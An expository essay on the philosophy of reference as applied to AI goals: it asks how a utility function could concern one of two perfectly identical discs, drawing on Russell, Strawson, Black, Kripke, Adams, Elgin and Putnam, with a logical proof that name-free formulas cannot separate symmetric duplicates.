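# How a formal objective can refer to one object among perfect duplicates

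## The problem: one disc, an exact copy, and a goal written as a formula

Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it stands for, such as the relation between the name "Barcelona" and the city. Philosophers have disputed for more than a century what makes a word attach to a particular object, a question set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003). Speakers usually get by without an answer, because they can point at things and correct each other's mistakes. The question is harder to avoid when someone writes an artificial agent's goal as a formal objective, a mathematical function that scores states or histories of the world. If the designer wants the objective to concern one particular object, something has to connect a symbol in the formula with that object.

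Suppose an engineer builds an AI whose only task is to keep a certain data disc, disc A, intact. Another disc, disc B, matches A particle for particle, with the same scratches and data. The engineer means A, but any general description of A, whether by size, material or contents, also fits B.

Real discs would hardly match this closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* gives the example of two drink cans fresh from the factory, one of which may have an extra atom. But a difference like that would not explain what ties the engineer's goal to A. If A had one more atom than B, "the disc with more atoms" would fit only A, but the engineer has never counted the atoms and would still have meant A if B had the extra one. The example can therefore ignore such differences and treat the discs as exact duplicates.

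### How far the copying goes

A description here is a phrase of the form "the so-and-so", and it picks out an object when exactly one thing fits it. How useful a description is to the engineer depends on how much of the world is duplicated.

**Case 1: a copy in different surroundings.** Disc A lies in a vault inside a mountain and disc B in a warehouse by a harbour. The discs are duplicates, so they share all their internal properties, down to the arrangement of their particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), the metaphysician David Lewis held that a perfect duplicate of a thing has all of its intrinsic properties, the ones it has purely because of how it is itself. Mass is intrinsic, but weight depends on what else is nearby, and duplicates in different surroundings will differ in properties of that sort. Theodore Sider's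 *Intrinsic Properties* quotes a stricter definition that Lewis gave later, on which duplicates have exactly the same perfectly natural properties (roughly, the basic properties that mark real similarities among things), and their parts pair off so that each part matches its partner. The engineer can still refer to A by writing "the disc in this vault", because only A is there.

**Case 2: copied surroundings.** Far away there is a duplicate Earth, with its own mountain, vault, engineer and AI. "The disc in a vault inside a mountain" now fits both discs. "The disc in this vault" still picks out A when the engineer on our Earth says it, but the engineer on the other Earth uses the same words to mean B. The two AIs run the same program and contain exactly the same formula, so if one has a goal about A and the other a goal about B, the formula can't explain the difference. (This differs from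 Hilary Putnam's better-known Twin Earth, where, as Raatikainen recounts in *Theories of Reference*, the liquid in the lakes has a different chemical make-up from water, so a chemist could tell the planets apart.) The two skies may differ beyond the copied region. If they do, a long enough description would separate A from B, but neither engineer can see what it would have to include.

**Case 3: a symmetrical universe.** The universe consists of two matching halves, with A in one and B in the other. The discs are indiscernible, meaning that they share every pure property, including their relations to their surroundings. A property is pure if it can be stated without mentioning any particular object, place or time. "Next to the Eiffel Tower" is impure because it mentions a particular tower. "Lying in a vault" and "lying a billion light years from a disc exactly like it" are pure, and both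 are true of A and of B. The discs do differ in one impure property, being identical with A, but the engineer can't use that difference unless "A" already refers to one of them.

The philosopher Max Black made cases like the third famous in 1952 with a universe containing nothing but two identical iron spheres. Some philosophers deny that such a universe is possible. Ian Hacking replied that a person who tries to imagine it might just as well be imagining one sphere at a distance from itself. Robert Adams argued in 1979 that if there could be two spheres alike in everything except that one is a degree warmer, there could surely be two with the same temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records objections to both arguments. The dispute matters little to an engineer, because with a duplicate Earth, no description that anyone is in a position to write can single out one of the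 duplicates. The symmetrical universe is the cleaner test, because even a writer who knew every general fact about it could not write a description that did so.

### The discs inside a utility function

Agent theorists usually call a formal objective a utility function. The simplest version, given in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024), is a function *u*: *S* → ℝ that assigns a number to each state in the set *S* of possible states. A state is one specific combination of values for the properties of everything in the environment. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the function scores whole histories of states. It defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the agent's program need not contain it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter assign a utility to each possible history of interaction, which is a sequence of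 the agent's actions and the inputs it receives. One of their reasons is that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may require a utility function that a user can specify. They also note that frontier systems are mainly pre-trained by next-token prediction. A utility function is therefore an idealised model of a goal, and few current systems acquired their goals from a formula someone wrote down.

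The engineer wants a function that gives 1 to every outcome in which disc A survives and 0 to every other outcome. A history of actions and inputs is poorly suited to defining this function, because it records the discs only through camera images and sensor readings, which are the same for A and B. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, similarly objects to goals defined by inputs, because designers care about changes in the environment and the agent's inputs are only a proxy for those changes. De Blanc defines utility on the states of the agent's ontology, its model of what exists, which allows goals about distant physical objects. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains that the specifications in a utility function of this kind have to bind to structures in the model that the agent learns, and that the binding can change or fail. With two identical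 discs, a specification could also bind equally well to two structures.

A function that receives only general descriptions can't distinguish outcomes that differ only in which object is which. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke counts 36 possible results for two dice, A and B, because "A shows 6 and B shows 5" is a different result from "A shows 5 and B shows 6". Describing the results only by their qualities, as in "one die shows 6, the other 5", gives 21. Likewise, two discs that can each end up intact or destroyed have four possible outcomes with labels and three without.

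| Outcome with labels | Score the engineer wants | Outcome without labels |
|---|---|---|
| A intact, B intact | 1 | two discs intact |
| A intact, B destroyed | 1 | one intact, one destroyed |
| A destroyed, B intact | 0 | one intact, one destroyed |
| A destroyed, B destroyed | 0 | two discs destroyed |

If the outcomes are unlabelled, the engineer's goal is not a function of them, because "one intact, one destroyed" would have to score both 1 and 0. In case 1, the engineer can easily fix this by adding locations to the outcomes, so that "the disc in the vault intact, the disc in the warehouse destroyed" gets its own score. In the symmetrical universe, the engineer can add only the labels.

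Kripke considered labels legitimate. In the state where A shows 6, the question of how we know that it is A showing the 6 does not arise, because the label is part of how we specified the state. He was more cautious about whole universes, and did not assert that two of them could differ only in which object is which. Some philosophers hold that they could not, because the purely qualitative facts settle all the facts. If they are right, the two middle rows of the table describe a single outcome in the symmetrical universe, and no goal could rank one above the other.

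Even if labels are allowed, someone has to specify what each one refers to. In de Blanc's mathematics, how a goal carries over from one model to another depends only on the structure of the models, and explicitly not on the names of their states. Alignment theorists call a related difficulty the pointers problem, after John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem*, which locates the conceptual difficulty more in the link between a person's values and the things they concern than in the values themselves.

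### Why a rigid name is not enough

An obvious move is to give disc A a proper name and put the name in the formula. Kripke calls names "rigid designators", meaning that a name stands for the same object in every possible situation in which that object exists. The description "the disc on the top shelf" is not rigid, because it stands for A but would have stood for B if the engineer had shelved the discs the other way round. If "Alpha" is a name for A, it stands for A in both situations, just as "Nixon" still stands for Nixon when we imagine him losing the 1968 election.

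Rigidity is useful in a goal. Suppose the formula rewards the AI at each moment for the good condition of the disc on the top shelf, whichever disc that is. The AI could put B in A's place, melt A, and lose no reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* extends rigidity from possible situations to times. A name that is rigid in both ways prevents this swap, because the reward still depends on A's condition after A leaves the shelf.

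But the definition of rigidity only requires an expression to keep the same object from one situation to the next. It doesn't explain what makes the expression stand for that object and not another. Philosophers call settling this "fixing the reference." Kripke describes a ceremony that both fixes the reference and makes the expression rigid: "Let 'a' (rigidly) denote the unique object that actually has property *F*." In case 1 the engineer can perform it by taking *F* to be the property of lying in a vault inside a mountain, provided no other disc lies in one. In the symmetrical universe the ceremony fails for every pure property the engineer might try, because if A has *F*, so does B, and then no unique object has it. Taking *F* to be the property of being A doesn't help, because the ceremony would then rely on the name it was supposed to introduce.

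The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has examples showing that terms in ordinary language can also have either feature without the other. A speaker can introduce "Joy" as a rigid name for the most joy-filled individual, whoever that is, without pointing at anyone. A speaker can also point at an old painting and let "Originalowner" stand, in each possible situation, for whoever first owned it there. "Originalowner" has a solid connection to a physical object, the painting, but stands for different people in different situations.

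One could reply, following Kripke, that we may simply stipulate that we are talking about A. When people say that Nixon might have lost, they specify that the situation involves Nixon, without first searching other possible situations for someone with his qualities. The encyclopedia calls this appeal to stipulation "more like a promissory note" than an explanation, since it leaves open how the speaker refers to the right object. Kripke's own examples suggest an answer. Of a table that might have been in another room, Kripke remarks, "I have the table in my hands, I can point to it." A speaker in that position can stipulate freely because the reference is already in place, but writing the letter "A" in a formula does not establish that reference.

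### Telling the discs apart, and caring which one survives

What makes the goal about A is a separate question from whether the AI can tell which disc is A. Suppose the engineer has given the AI a goal about A, and someone shuffles the two discs overnight. In the morning the AI has no way to know which is which, and can at best assign each a probability of one half. The goal is still about A; otherwise there would be nothing for the AI to be uncertain about. Conversely, an AI with a good camera can track the left-hand and right-hand discs without ever mixing them up, even though nothing in its formula makes the goal concern the left-hand one. Kripke similarly separates the question of whether Nixon might have failed to be human from the question of whether we have evidence that he is human.

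Whether anyone should care which disc survives is a question about value. Leibniz's classic argument for indifference is that if two things shared all their intrinsic properties, swapping them would make the world no less valuable, so God would have had no reason to put them one way round rather than the other. That sounds right for a data disc, at least if people want it only for its data. An engineer persuaded by the argument could write a different goal, to keep at least one of the discs intact, which treats A and B alike and can be written without referring to A. But people do not feel this way about everything. Kripke remarks that Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 election to Nixon, could not care less whether someone else, however similar, would have won. A parent offered a perfect duplicate of a child would presumably feel the same, and more strongly. Somebody may sensibly want a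 goal about one particular object, and whether such a goal is possible does not depend on whether it is wise for the disc.

The oldest account of what could make the goal about A is descriptivism, the view that an expression refers to whatever fits the description associated with it, but this cannot single out one of two indiscernible discs. Most of the other proposals belong to three families. Causal-historical theories hold that a name refers to the object at the origin of the chain of uses that led to the present use. Indexical accounts use words such as "I", "here" and "this", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when, to identify A by its relation to the agent's own position. The third family assigns the reference to the most natural candidate or, if none stands out, to one that somebody picks arbitrarily.

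## Why descriptions cannot choose between duplicates, 1905 to 1959

The standard analysis of phrases such as "the disc in the vault" comes from Bertrand Russell's *On Denoting* (1905). Russell took the word "the", strictly used, to involve uniqueness. "The father of Charles II was executed" then means that someone fathered Charles II, that nobody else did, and that this person died by execution. In modern notation, "the F is G" becomes

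∃*x* (*Fx* ∧ ∀*y* (*Fy* → *y* = *x*) ∧ *Gx*)

or in words: there is an *x* that is F, anything that is F is identical with *x*, and *x* is G. No part of the formula corresponds to "the F" on its own. If two things are F, the uniqueness clause fails, and Russell counts every sentence of the form "the F is G" as false.

This has odd effects when a goal contains a description. Suppose the AI scores 1 if "the disc exists" is true at the end of the day, and a melted disc no longer counts as a disc. If A and B are both intact then, the score is 0 because there are two discs. The AI can raise it to 1 by melting either one. If the formula instead uses "the disc that existed at the start", two discs fit the description and the score is 0 whatever the AI does.

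A penalty also fails. Russell points out that when a description is in a sentence that is part of a longer one, it can be expanded within the shorter sentence or within the longer one, with different results. For example, "it is not the case that the disc that existed at the start has melted" contains the shorter sentence "the disc that existed at the start has melted". If the description is expanded within that shorter sentence, the longer one denies that exactly one disc existed at the start and has since melted. With two discs at the start, the denial is true, so the AI keeps a full score even after melting both.

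P. F. Strawson argued against Russell in 1950 that people often use "the F" to pick something out for a listener, not to assert that exactly one F exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* gives the example of someone standing in front of the family car and saying, "The car will not start." The family knows which car is meant, although the world contains many cars. Strawson thought that when nothing fits the description, the remark may be neither true nor false. The engineer's formula would then have no truth value instead of being false, but "the disc" still would not refer to A on either view when both discs fit the description.

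Russell's own example also relies on a name. "The father of Charles II" fits one man because "Charles II" already stands for one man. If "a king" replaces the name, the description fits many men.

### A copy of the whole region

Strawson returned to the problem in *Individuals* (1959), which asks how a listener knows which thing a speaker is talking about. If the thing is in view, the listener can pick it out by looking, which Strawson calls demonstrative identification. Identifying things out of view is harder. In Williams's account of the argument in *Problems of the Self*, the speaker then has only names and descriptions, names depend on descriptions, and any description may fit more than one thing. Even if a description fit exactly one thing, nobody could know that it did.

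*Transcendental response* (2022), a lecture handout on the book, illustrates this with Gustav Mahler. Someone might identify Mahler as the author of the Sixth Symphony, the husband of Alma Mahler and the Austrian composer who died in 1911. But some region in Tibet or on Jupiter might contain another person who fits all of this. More detail won't rule this person out, because that region could match the added detail too.

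The possibility of a distant duplicate, however far-fetched it may seem, bears on what fixes a name's reference. Nobody has searched Jupiter for a second Mahler, yet concert-goers can talk about Mahler. If a copy turned up there, they would hardly conclude that the name had never stood for anyone in particular. So it seems that their talk is about the Mahler on Earth for some reason other than his being the only person who fits the description.

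Strawson gives two answers. The "practical" one is that a listener often knows which range of things the speaker has in mind, and needn't worry about copies outside it. Williams objects that this is no answer, because the listener could know the range only by relating it to something directly in view. That is already Strawson's "theoretical" answer, that a description can relate the absent thing to something present. "The author of this page" fits one person even if there is a copy of the page elsewhere, because the copy is not this page. Similarly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone in 2018 can think of James I as the person who ascended the throne in 1603, given that it is now 2018. Strawson took these relations to be fundamentally spatial and temporal, in a single framework centred on what the thinker currently perceives.

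The engineer can use this answer by standing in the vault and thinking of A as "the disc on this shelf". Williams doubts that Strawson has explained how this works. Strawson holds that people know their own place in the framework, but knowing "I am here now" doesn't relate the speaker to anything else. The speaker must also know which place "here" is, and identifying that place takes a further reference.

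Strawson also claims that a speaker must always have some description, other than "the one I have in mind", that fits only the intended thing. Williams replies that if descriptions ultimately depend on pointing, pointing can't in turn depend on them. If that is right, some acts of reference must succeed without a description. Philosophers worked out detailed theories of words like "this" and "here" only from 1977 on, and a formula made up only of general terms contains no such words.

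### Two iron spheres and nobody to point

Seven years before *Individuals*, Max Black's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952) described a universe with nobody in it to point at anything. The paper is a dialogue between a speaker who defends the principle that no two things share all their properties and a critic who offers a counterexample. The critic describes a universe containing only two spheres of chemically pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature, colour and so on.

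The defender begins an objection with "Consider one of the spheres, *a*", and the critic interrupts, "Which one do you want me to consider?" The defender finds this foolish, since someone who hears "Take any book off the shelf" doesn't ask which book. The critic replies that people know how to take a book off a shelf, but nobody knows how to identify one of two spheres that are alone in space and alike in every respect.

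The defender then asks whether the critic can at least imagine that one sphere has the name "a". The critic replies, "My spheres don't yet have names." The critic can imagine a visitor who arrives, sees one sphere on the left and calls it "a", but a universe with a visitor is different from the one under discussion.

The critic also anticipates the proposal that "a" could mean the sphere that would be the first to get a red mark if anyone came along and made one. The critic compares this to speaking of the first daisy on the lawn that a child would pick if a child came by, which doesn't now distinguish any daisy from the others. The proposal is, if anything, weaker for the spheres than for the daisies. A real lawn may have a gate at one end, with some daisies closer to it, and such facts might settle which daisy a child would reach first. The universe of the spheres is symmetrical, so nothing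 in it could settle which one a visitor would mark.

Finally, the defender asks the critic to think of one sphere, no matter which. The critic answers that a person can name a spider in the garden after catching it or describing it uniquely, but can't pick one out "by just thinking". The defender's request is like the hope of mathematicians who thought that talk of an Axiom of Choice would let them choose a member of a collection without any criterion. The axiom states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that selects one member from each, but it doesn't specify any particular function. A single pair of spheres doesn't require the axiom, because elementary set theory provides two such functions, one for each sphere. Choosing between the functions is as hard as choosing between the spheres. A mathematician may still write "let *a* be one of the spheres", but can then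 prove about *a* only what is true of both.

Later in the dialogue the critic allows a traveller to name the spheres Castor and Pollux, on condition that the defender doesn't use the names. The defender uses them anyway, arguing that being two miles from Castor is a different property from being two miles from Pollux, since many bodies could have one and lack the other. The critic calls the names "a" and "b" in disguise. When the defender insists that the properties must exist even if nobody can name them, the critic answers, "You can't speak, but you won't be silent." The defender could be right that such properties exist, but an engineer couldn't use a property that nobody can write down.

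Black's critic adds that the universe could also contain rulers, weddings and the Battle of Waterloo, provided that everything on one side of a plane had its double on the other. The defender objects that one Napoleon would then have his heart on the left and the other on the right. For the same reason, a mirror image of disc A would not be a duplicate, because its data track would wind the other way. The critic switches to symmetry about a central point, which is supposed to give the twins the same handedness. But in three dimensions, sending everything to the point directly opposite also turns left hands into right hands, while a half-turn about an axis does not. So the symmetrical universe of case 3 is best taken as two halves that would change places under a half-turn about an empty axis, with A in one half and B in the other.

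### A proof that covers every description

Black's critic turns down one proposed name at a time. A standard result in logic deals with all possible descriptions together.

A structure is a set of objects with stated properties and relations, such as "is a disc" or "is inside". An automorphism π is a rearrangement of the objects that preserves these properties and relations. π(*c*) is the object whose place *c* takes. No two objects take the same place, and a stated property or relation holds for some objects exactly when it holds for the objects whose places they take. In the symmetrical universe, the half-turn is an automorphism, and π(A) = B.

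A name-free formula contains only variables, words for the stated properties and relations, the identity sign, "not", "and" and "there is". These are enough to define the other logical words, including Russell's "the".

**Theorem.** If π is an automorphism, a name-free formula is true of objects *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ exactly when it is true of π(*c*₁), …, π(*c*ₙ). In particular, if π(*a*) = *b*, every name-free formula that is true of *a* is true of *b*.

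The proof is by induction. It shows that the theorem holds for the simplest formulas, and then that it holds for each kind of longer formula if it holds for the formulas it is built from.

1. **Stated properties and relations.** Here the theorem just repeats the definition of an automorphism.
2. **Identity.** No two objects take the same place, so *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the same object exactly when π(*c*₁) and π(*c*₂) are.
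3. **"Not".** If ψ is true of *c* exactly when it is true of π(*c*), then "not ψ" is also true of both or of neither.
4. **"And".** If the theorem holds for ψ and for χ, then both are true of *c* exactly when both are true of π(*c*).
5. **"There is".** Suppose "there is a *y* such that ψ(*x*, *y*)" is true of *c*. Then ψ is true of *c* together with some object *d*. By assumption ψ is also true of π(*c*) together with π(*d*), so there is a suitable *y* for π(*c*) as well. Conversely, suppose ψ is true of π(*c*) together with some object *e*. Some object *d* takes the place of *e*, so *e* = π(*d*), and by assumption ψ is true of *c* together with *d*.

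(In steps 3 to 5, *c* can stand for several objects at once. Step 5 needs this, because it adds an object each time.)

Step 5 also shows why the engineer can't distinguish A from B by adding detail. If the guard outside A's vault has a scar and a limp, the half-turn takes that guard to another guard with a scar and a limp outside B's vault. Infinitely long formulas don't help either. Nor do formulas about sets of objects, because π takes every set to a matching set.

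The proof fails if A has a name, because "*x* = A" is true of A and false of B. Naming another object can also work. If the engineer has a name for one pebble on the vault floor, "the disc nearest to that pebble" fits A alone. This is Strawson's theoretical answer again, in which one thing identified directly can support any number of descriptions. A name for something that the half-turn leaves in place, such as the axis, would not help.

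The argument needs a small change for the duplicate Earth of case 2. The two skies may differ, and if they do, no automorphism of the whole universe takes A to B. Suppose a formula concerns only things within a light year of the disc, and the copied regions extend further than that. Let π match the things around A with the things around B. The same five steps then show that the formula is true of A exactly when it is true of B.

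### Scoring the four outcomes

Goals score whole outcomes, so the engineer needs a slightly more general version of the theorem. If π maps the objects of one outcome onto the objects of another, again preserving every stated property and relation, the same five steps show that a name-free sentence is true in both outcomes or in neither. In the symmetrical universe, the half-turn maps the outcome in which only A survives onto the one in which only B survives, so any name-free goal must score the two equally.

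| Outcome | "Some disc survives" | "Exactly one disc survives" | "Both discs survive" | Goal the engineer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A survives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B survives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither survives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are 16 ways to assign ones and zeros to four outcomes. In eight of them the two middle rows have the same score, and the engineer can produce each of these by combining the sentences in the table with "and", "or" and "not". The goal the engineer wants is one of the other eight, so every name-free goal gives at least one of the middle rows the wrong score.

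"Some disc survives" and "both discs survive" each get only one row wrong, the fewest possible for a goal that doesn't name a disc. With "some disc survives", an AI that can easily protect B has no reason to protect A. With "both discs survive", the AI has no reason to save A from a fire that has already destroyed B. "Exactly one disc survives", which is how "the disc survives" would be understood under Russell's analysis of "the disc exists", is worse because it rewards the AI for destroying a disc when both are intact.

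A graded score helps somewhat. An AI that earns a point for each surviving disc will try to save both, and will keep protecting A if B burns. But when it can save only one disc, it has no reason to choose A over B.

The middle rows can occur only in some universes. If deterministic laws treated the two halves of the symmetrical universe alike, anything that happened to A would happen to B at the same moment. Only the first and last rows would then be possible, and in those the wanted goal agrees with both "some disc survives" and "both discs survive". Black's defender makes a related point when the critic imagines the twins starting to behave differently: "You can't have your universe and change it too." In the symmetrical universe, the middle rows require chance, such as a radioactive atom that decays in one half and not in the other. In case 2, they can also arise if something from beyond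 the copied region reaches one Earth first.

### Relations and coordinates

In case 1 a relational description is enough for the engineer. Only A lay in a vault at the start, so "the disc that lay in a vault at the start survives" scores 1, 1, 0, 0. In case 3 the theorem rules out all such descriptions, though people may still feel that space ought to separate the discs. Black's defender observes that each sphere is at some distance from the other but not from itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such pairs weakly discernible, meaning that one stands in some relation to the other but not to itself. This shows that there are two spheres but doesn't pick one out, because each is at a distance from a sphere. Black's critic likewise notes that the combined field of two very close magnetic poles can show that there are two, even if nobody can examine them separately.

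Coordinates can pick out one disc only after someone chooses which direction is positive. Suppose the origin is on the axis, A is at (5, 0, 0) and B is at (−5, 0, 0), and an engineer tells the AI to protect the disc that starts at (5, 0, 0). No general fact about the symmetrical universe favours either direction as positive. The engineer in A's half can choose one by pointing, but the engineer in B's half will then point the opposite way and write down the same coordinates for B.

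Descriptions still cannot choose between the discs if space consists of points that exist whether or not anything occupies them, as Newton thought, because those points are as alike as the discs. Elgin (2025), in *Haeccities and the triviality of the identity of indiscernibles*, notes that Newtonian space has no natural origin, and that people refer to its points by how those points relate to them.

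### If no two things are indiscernible

Another reply is that case 3 is impossible because no two things could share all their pure properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another argument for this by Michael Della Rocca, who holds that if two things did share them, nothing would explain why they were two. It also reports the suggestion that Black's readers are really imagining one scattered object that fills two spherical regions.

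Critics have also challenged Robert Adams's argument from two spheres that differ by one degree. *The argument from almost indiscernibles* examines what supports the step from "nearly alike" to "exactly alike". According to the encyclopedia, Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra has argued that either the step lacks adequate support, or one can reach the conclusion without mentioning nearly identical spheres. But he has a separate argument for the same conclusion, which starts with two intrinsic duplicates placed symmetrically in a world with other contents and then subtracts everything else.

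If the deniers are right, every object has a pure description that fits nothing else, but this is of limited help to the engineer. In case 2, the description might have to cover most of the sky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the principle applies only within a single possible world, so different objects can have the same pure properties in different worlds. But a goal has to score many possible situations. Even if "the disc with more atoms" fits only A today, it would fit B if an AI chipped enough atoms off A.

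The description "the disc that had more atoms at the start" blocks that trick, but the goal would still be about B in any starting state where B had more atoms.

### The property of being disc A

Only A has the property of being disc A, which philosophers call its thisness, or haecceity. In *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, Adams (1979) asks whether the world consists only of purely qualitative facts or whether thisness is also fundamental. Leibniz, Russell and Ayer took the qualitative view. Scotus, Kant and Peirce accepted primitive thisness, and Adams is inclined to agree with them. In *Actualism and Thisness*, Adams (1981) adds that Jimmy Carter's thisness is the property of being identical with Jimmy Carter, which does not involve being called "Jimmy Carter". Black's critic dismisses such properties and regards "*a* is identical with *a*" as a useless tautology.

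Even if everything Adams claims is true and disc A has a thisness, the engineer still needs something to make a name stand for A. The goal "*a* survives", where *a* is a name, scores 1, 1, 0, 0 if *a* stands for disc A, as the engineer wants, but 1, 0, 1, 0 if *a* stands for disc B.

Elgin argues that nothing could make a name refer to only one of two objects if they were truly indiscernible. A name stands for its object because of some feature the object has. If both spheres have that feature, the name is ambiguous, like "Mr. Smith". If only one has it, the spheres are not indiscernible. An ambiguous name can also make ordinary inferences fail. "Mr. Smith is bald" and "Mr. Smith is a dentist" don't imply that there is a bald dentist, because the sentences may be about different men.

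Elgin considers an objection in which two indiscernible observers stand between the spheres, facing each other, and each says, "*a* is the sphere to my left." They use the same words but refer to different spheres. Elgin replies that this makes the spheres discernible, because only one of them is "to the left of me." But that phrase refers to a particular person, so the property is impure. The spheres still share every pure property, including being to the left of one observer and to the right of another. So if "indiscernible" means sharing every pure property, each observer has referred to one of two indiscernible things. The observers can do this because each has a position of their own, which a name-free formula lacks.

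One could also hold that a name stands for one sphere and not the other for no reason. Elgin calls this primitive reference, interprets Shapiro's work on the numbers *i* and −*i* as a version of it, and considers it the most promising way to resist the argument. It is of little use to the engineer, because if nothing makes *a* stand for disc A, the engineer can do nothing to bring that about. Most philosophers of language would not accept it either. Elgin points out that even those who think a name means nothing beyond its object usually give a causal explanation of how the name came to have that object.

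## Names tied to objects by causal history, 1970 to 1975

The causal explanation that Elgin mentions goes back to Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke, who attacked descriptivism around 1970. Raatikainen recounts that both argued people use names successfully even when they know almost nothing about the bearer or are wrong about it. On the view that replaced descriptivism, a name's origin determines which object it refers to, whether or not the object fits what speakers believe. This would help an engineer refer to one of two matching discs, A and B, because a name that originated with A would refer to A even if B were exactly like it.

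### Too many people fit, or the wrong one does

Kripke admits that descriptivism seems as if it has to be true. If two people both have all the properties a speaker has in mind, "how can you say which one of them you're talking about?" The engineer has this problem with the discs. Kripke replies by looking at how people use the name of the physicist Richard Feynman. The man in the street will say that Feynman is a physicist or something, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, yet he still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. Speakers who seem better informed often give circular descriptions. They know that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but all they can say about the theory is that it is Einstein's.

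In Kripke's best-known example, a description fits exactly one person, but not the person the name refers to. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Kripke thinks that these people would plainly still be talking about Gödel when they used his name, whereas they would be talking about Schmidt if "Gödel" stood for whoever proved the theorem. He thinks the name would still refer to Gödel even if nobody had discovered the proof and a random scattering of atoms had put it on a piece of paper.

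The Schmidt story is fiction, but mistakes like it are common. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind actually discovered them.

The engineer could easily make a similar mistake in case 1, where A is in a vault and B is in a warehouse. Suppose the engineer holds A, names it "Alpha", and believes a colleague recorded it on Monday, but the colleague actually recorded B on Monday and A on Tuesday. The AI would guard B if "Alpha" meant "the disc recorded on Monday", but it would still guard A if "Alpha" refers to A because the engineer gave A that name.

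Donnellan had pointed out that even descriptions can work like this. A guest who says "the man drinking champagne" may be talking about a particular man whose glass contains something else. Kripke saw a difference between such descriptions and names. The guest will normally drop the description after learning what is in the glass, but people who learned of Gödel's fraud would still call him "Gödel".

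A descriptivist can try a safer description, such as "the man to whom most people attribute the theorem". Kripke objects that this is circular. People attribute the theorem to Gödel by using his name, so they must already be referring to him. If everyone tried to fix the reference in this way, the name would never come to refer to anyone.

In a footnote to *Individuals*, Strawson had a better idea, that one speaker's reference may depend on another's. A speaker could then use "Cicero" for the man whom Jones calls "Cicero". But suppose the speaker picked up the name from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, and now wrongly thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. By Strawson's rule, he is talking about the spy. Kripke says he is talking about the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain of communication, not the one the speaker believes in.

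### Naming an object and passing the name on

Kripke's account begins with a naming, which he calls a baptism. Someone points at an object and names it, or fixes the reference with a description. Urbain Leverrier, for example, may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, by describing it as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain other planets. Other people then learn the name and teach it to others. On first hearing the name, each learner must intend to use it for the same object as the person they heard it from. *Historical causal theories*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that learners don't have to remember who that person was.

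A causal chain linking a name to an object does not guarantee that the name refers to that object. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has a causal connection to the emperor, but the aardvark's name doesn't refer to him. Children's use of "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint without being about the saint. Kripke also considered a teacher who picks the name "George Smith" at random and tells a class that George Smith was the first to square the circle. The teacher's next-door neighbor happens to have that name, and Kripke was unsure whether the class's use of it refers to him. For these reasons Kripke claimed to offer only a better picture, not a full theory. His picture also assumes that speakers intend to keep a name's reference, so it explains reference using the notion of reference itself. And the simple version does not allow a name to change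 its bearer, as "Madagascar" apparently did.

The causal chain that determines what a name refers to runs through earlier uses of the name. Raatikainen corrects the common misreading that a name refers to whatever caused the speaker to utter it. If a friend's question causes someone to say "Aristotle", the name doesn't refer to the friend or the question.

According to *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023), Kripke held that the causal chain in the actual world fixes what a name refers to in every possible situation. This suits a utility function, which has to score outcomes that never happen. Once the engineer has named A, "Alpha" refers to A even in an imagined outcome where nobody gave A a name.

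An engineer can carry out the first step by picking up A and saying "Alpha". It is less clear what must happen for the name to refer to A when the engineer types it into the AI's formula. The philosopher Michael Devitt, who developed Kripke's picture into a theory, requires anyone who borrows a name to understand that the string of symbols is serving as a name, which a simple program can't do. Raatikainen is inclined to require less, perhaps only a rough grasp of how names work and no decision to use this one in a new way. Even that may be too much for a simple program, though whether language models can do it is now an open question. But the program may not need to borrow the name at all. The symbol in the formula can stand for A because the engineer uses it for A, just as a label on a drawer can carry a person's name although the drawer has no intentions.

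### Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, Hilary Putnam (1973) extended the attack on descriptivism to words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold". He describes a planet called Twin Earth, which is very like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and seas has a long and complicated chemical formula, abbreviated as XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell the two liquids apart, and the English speakers on Twin Earth call theirs "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same there, but after a chemical analysis they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

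Putnam then goes back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth. They have the same beliefs about what they call "water", and they may even be exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and thoughts. Putnam holds that Oscar₁'s word nonetheless applies to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, just as the words do two centuries later, after chemists have discovered what the two liquids are.

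Putnam uses the example to argue against holding two assumptions together. The first is that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the second is that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. In a longer paper, *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he explains that he means psychological states "in the narrow sense", which a person could be in even if nothing else existed. Ordinary jealousy is not narrow, because being jealous of someone requires that person to exist. If both assumptions held, two people in the same narrow state could not use a word for different things, but the Oscars do. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

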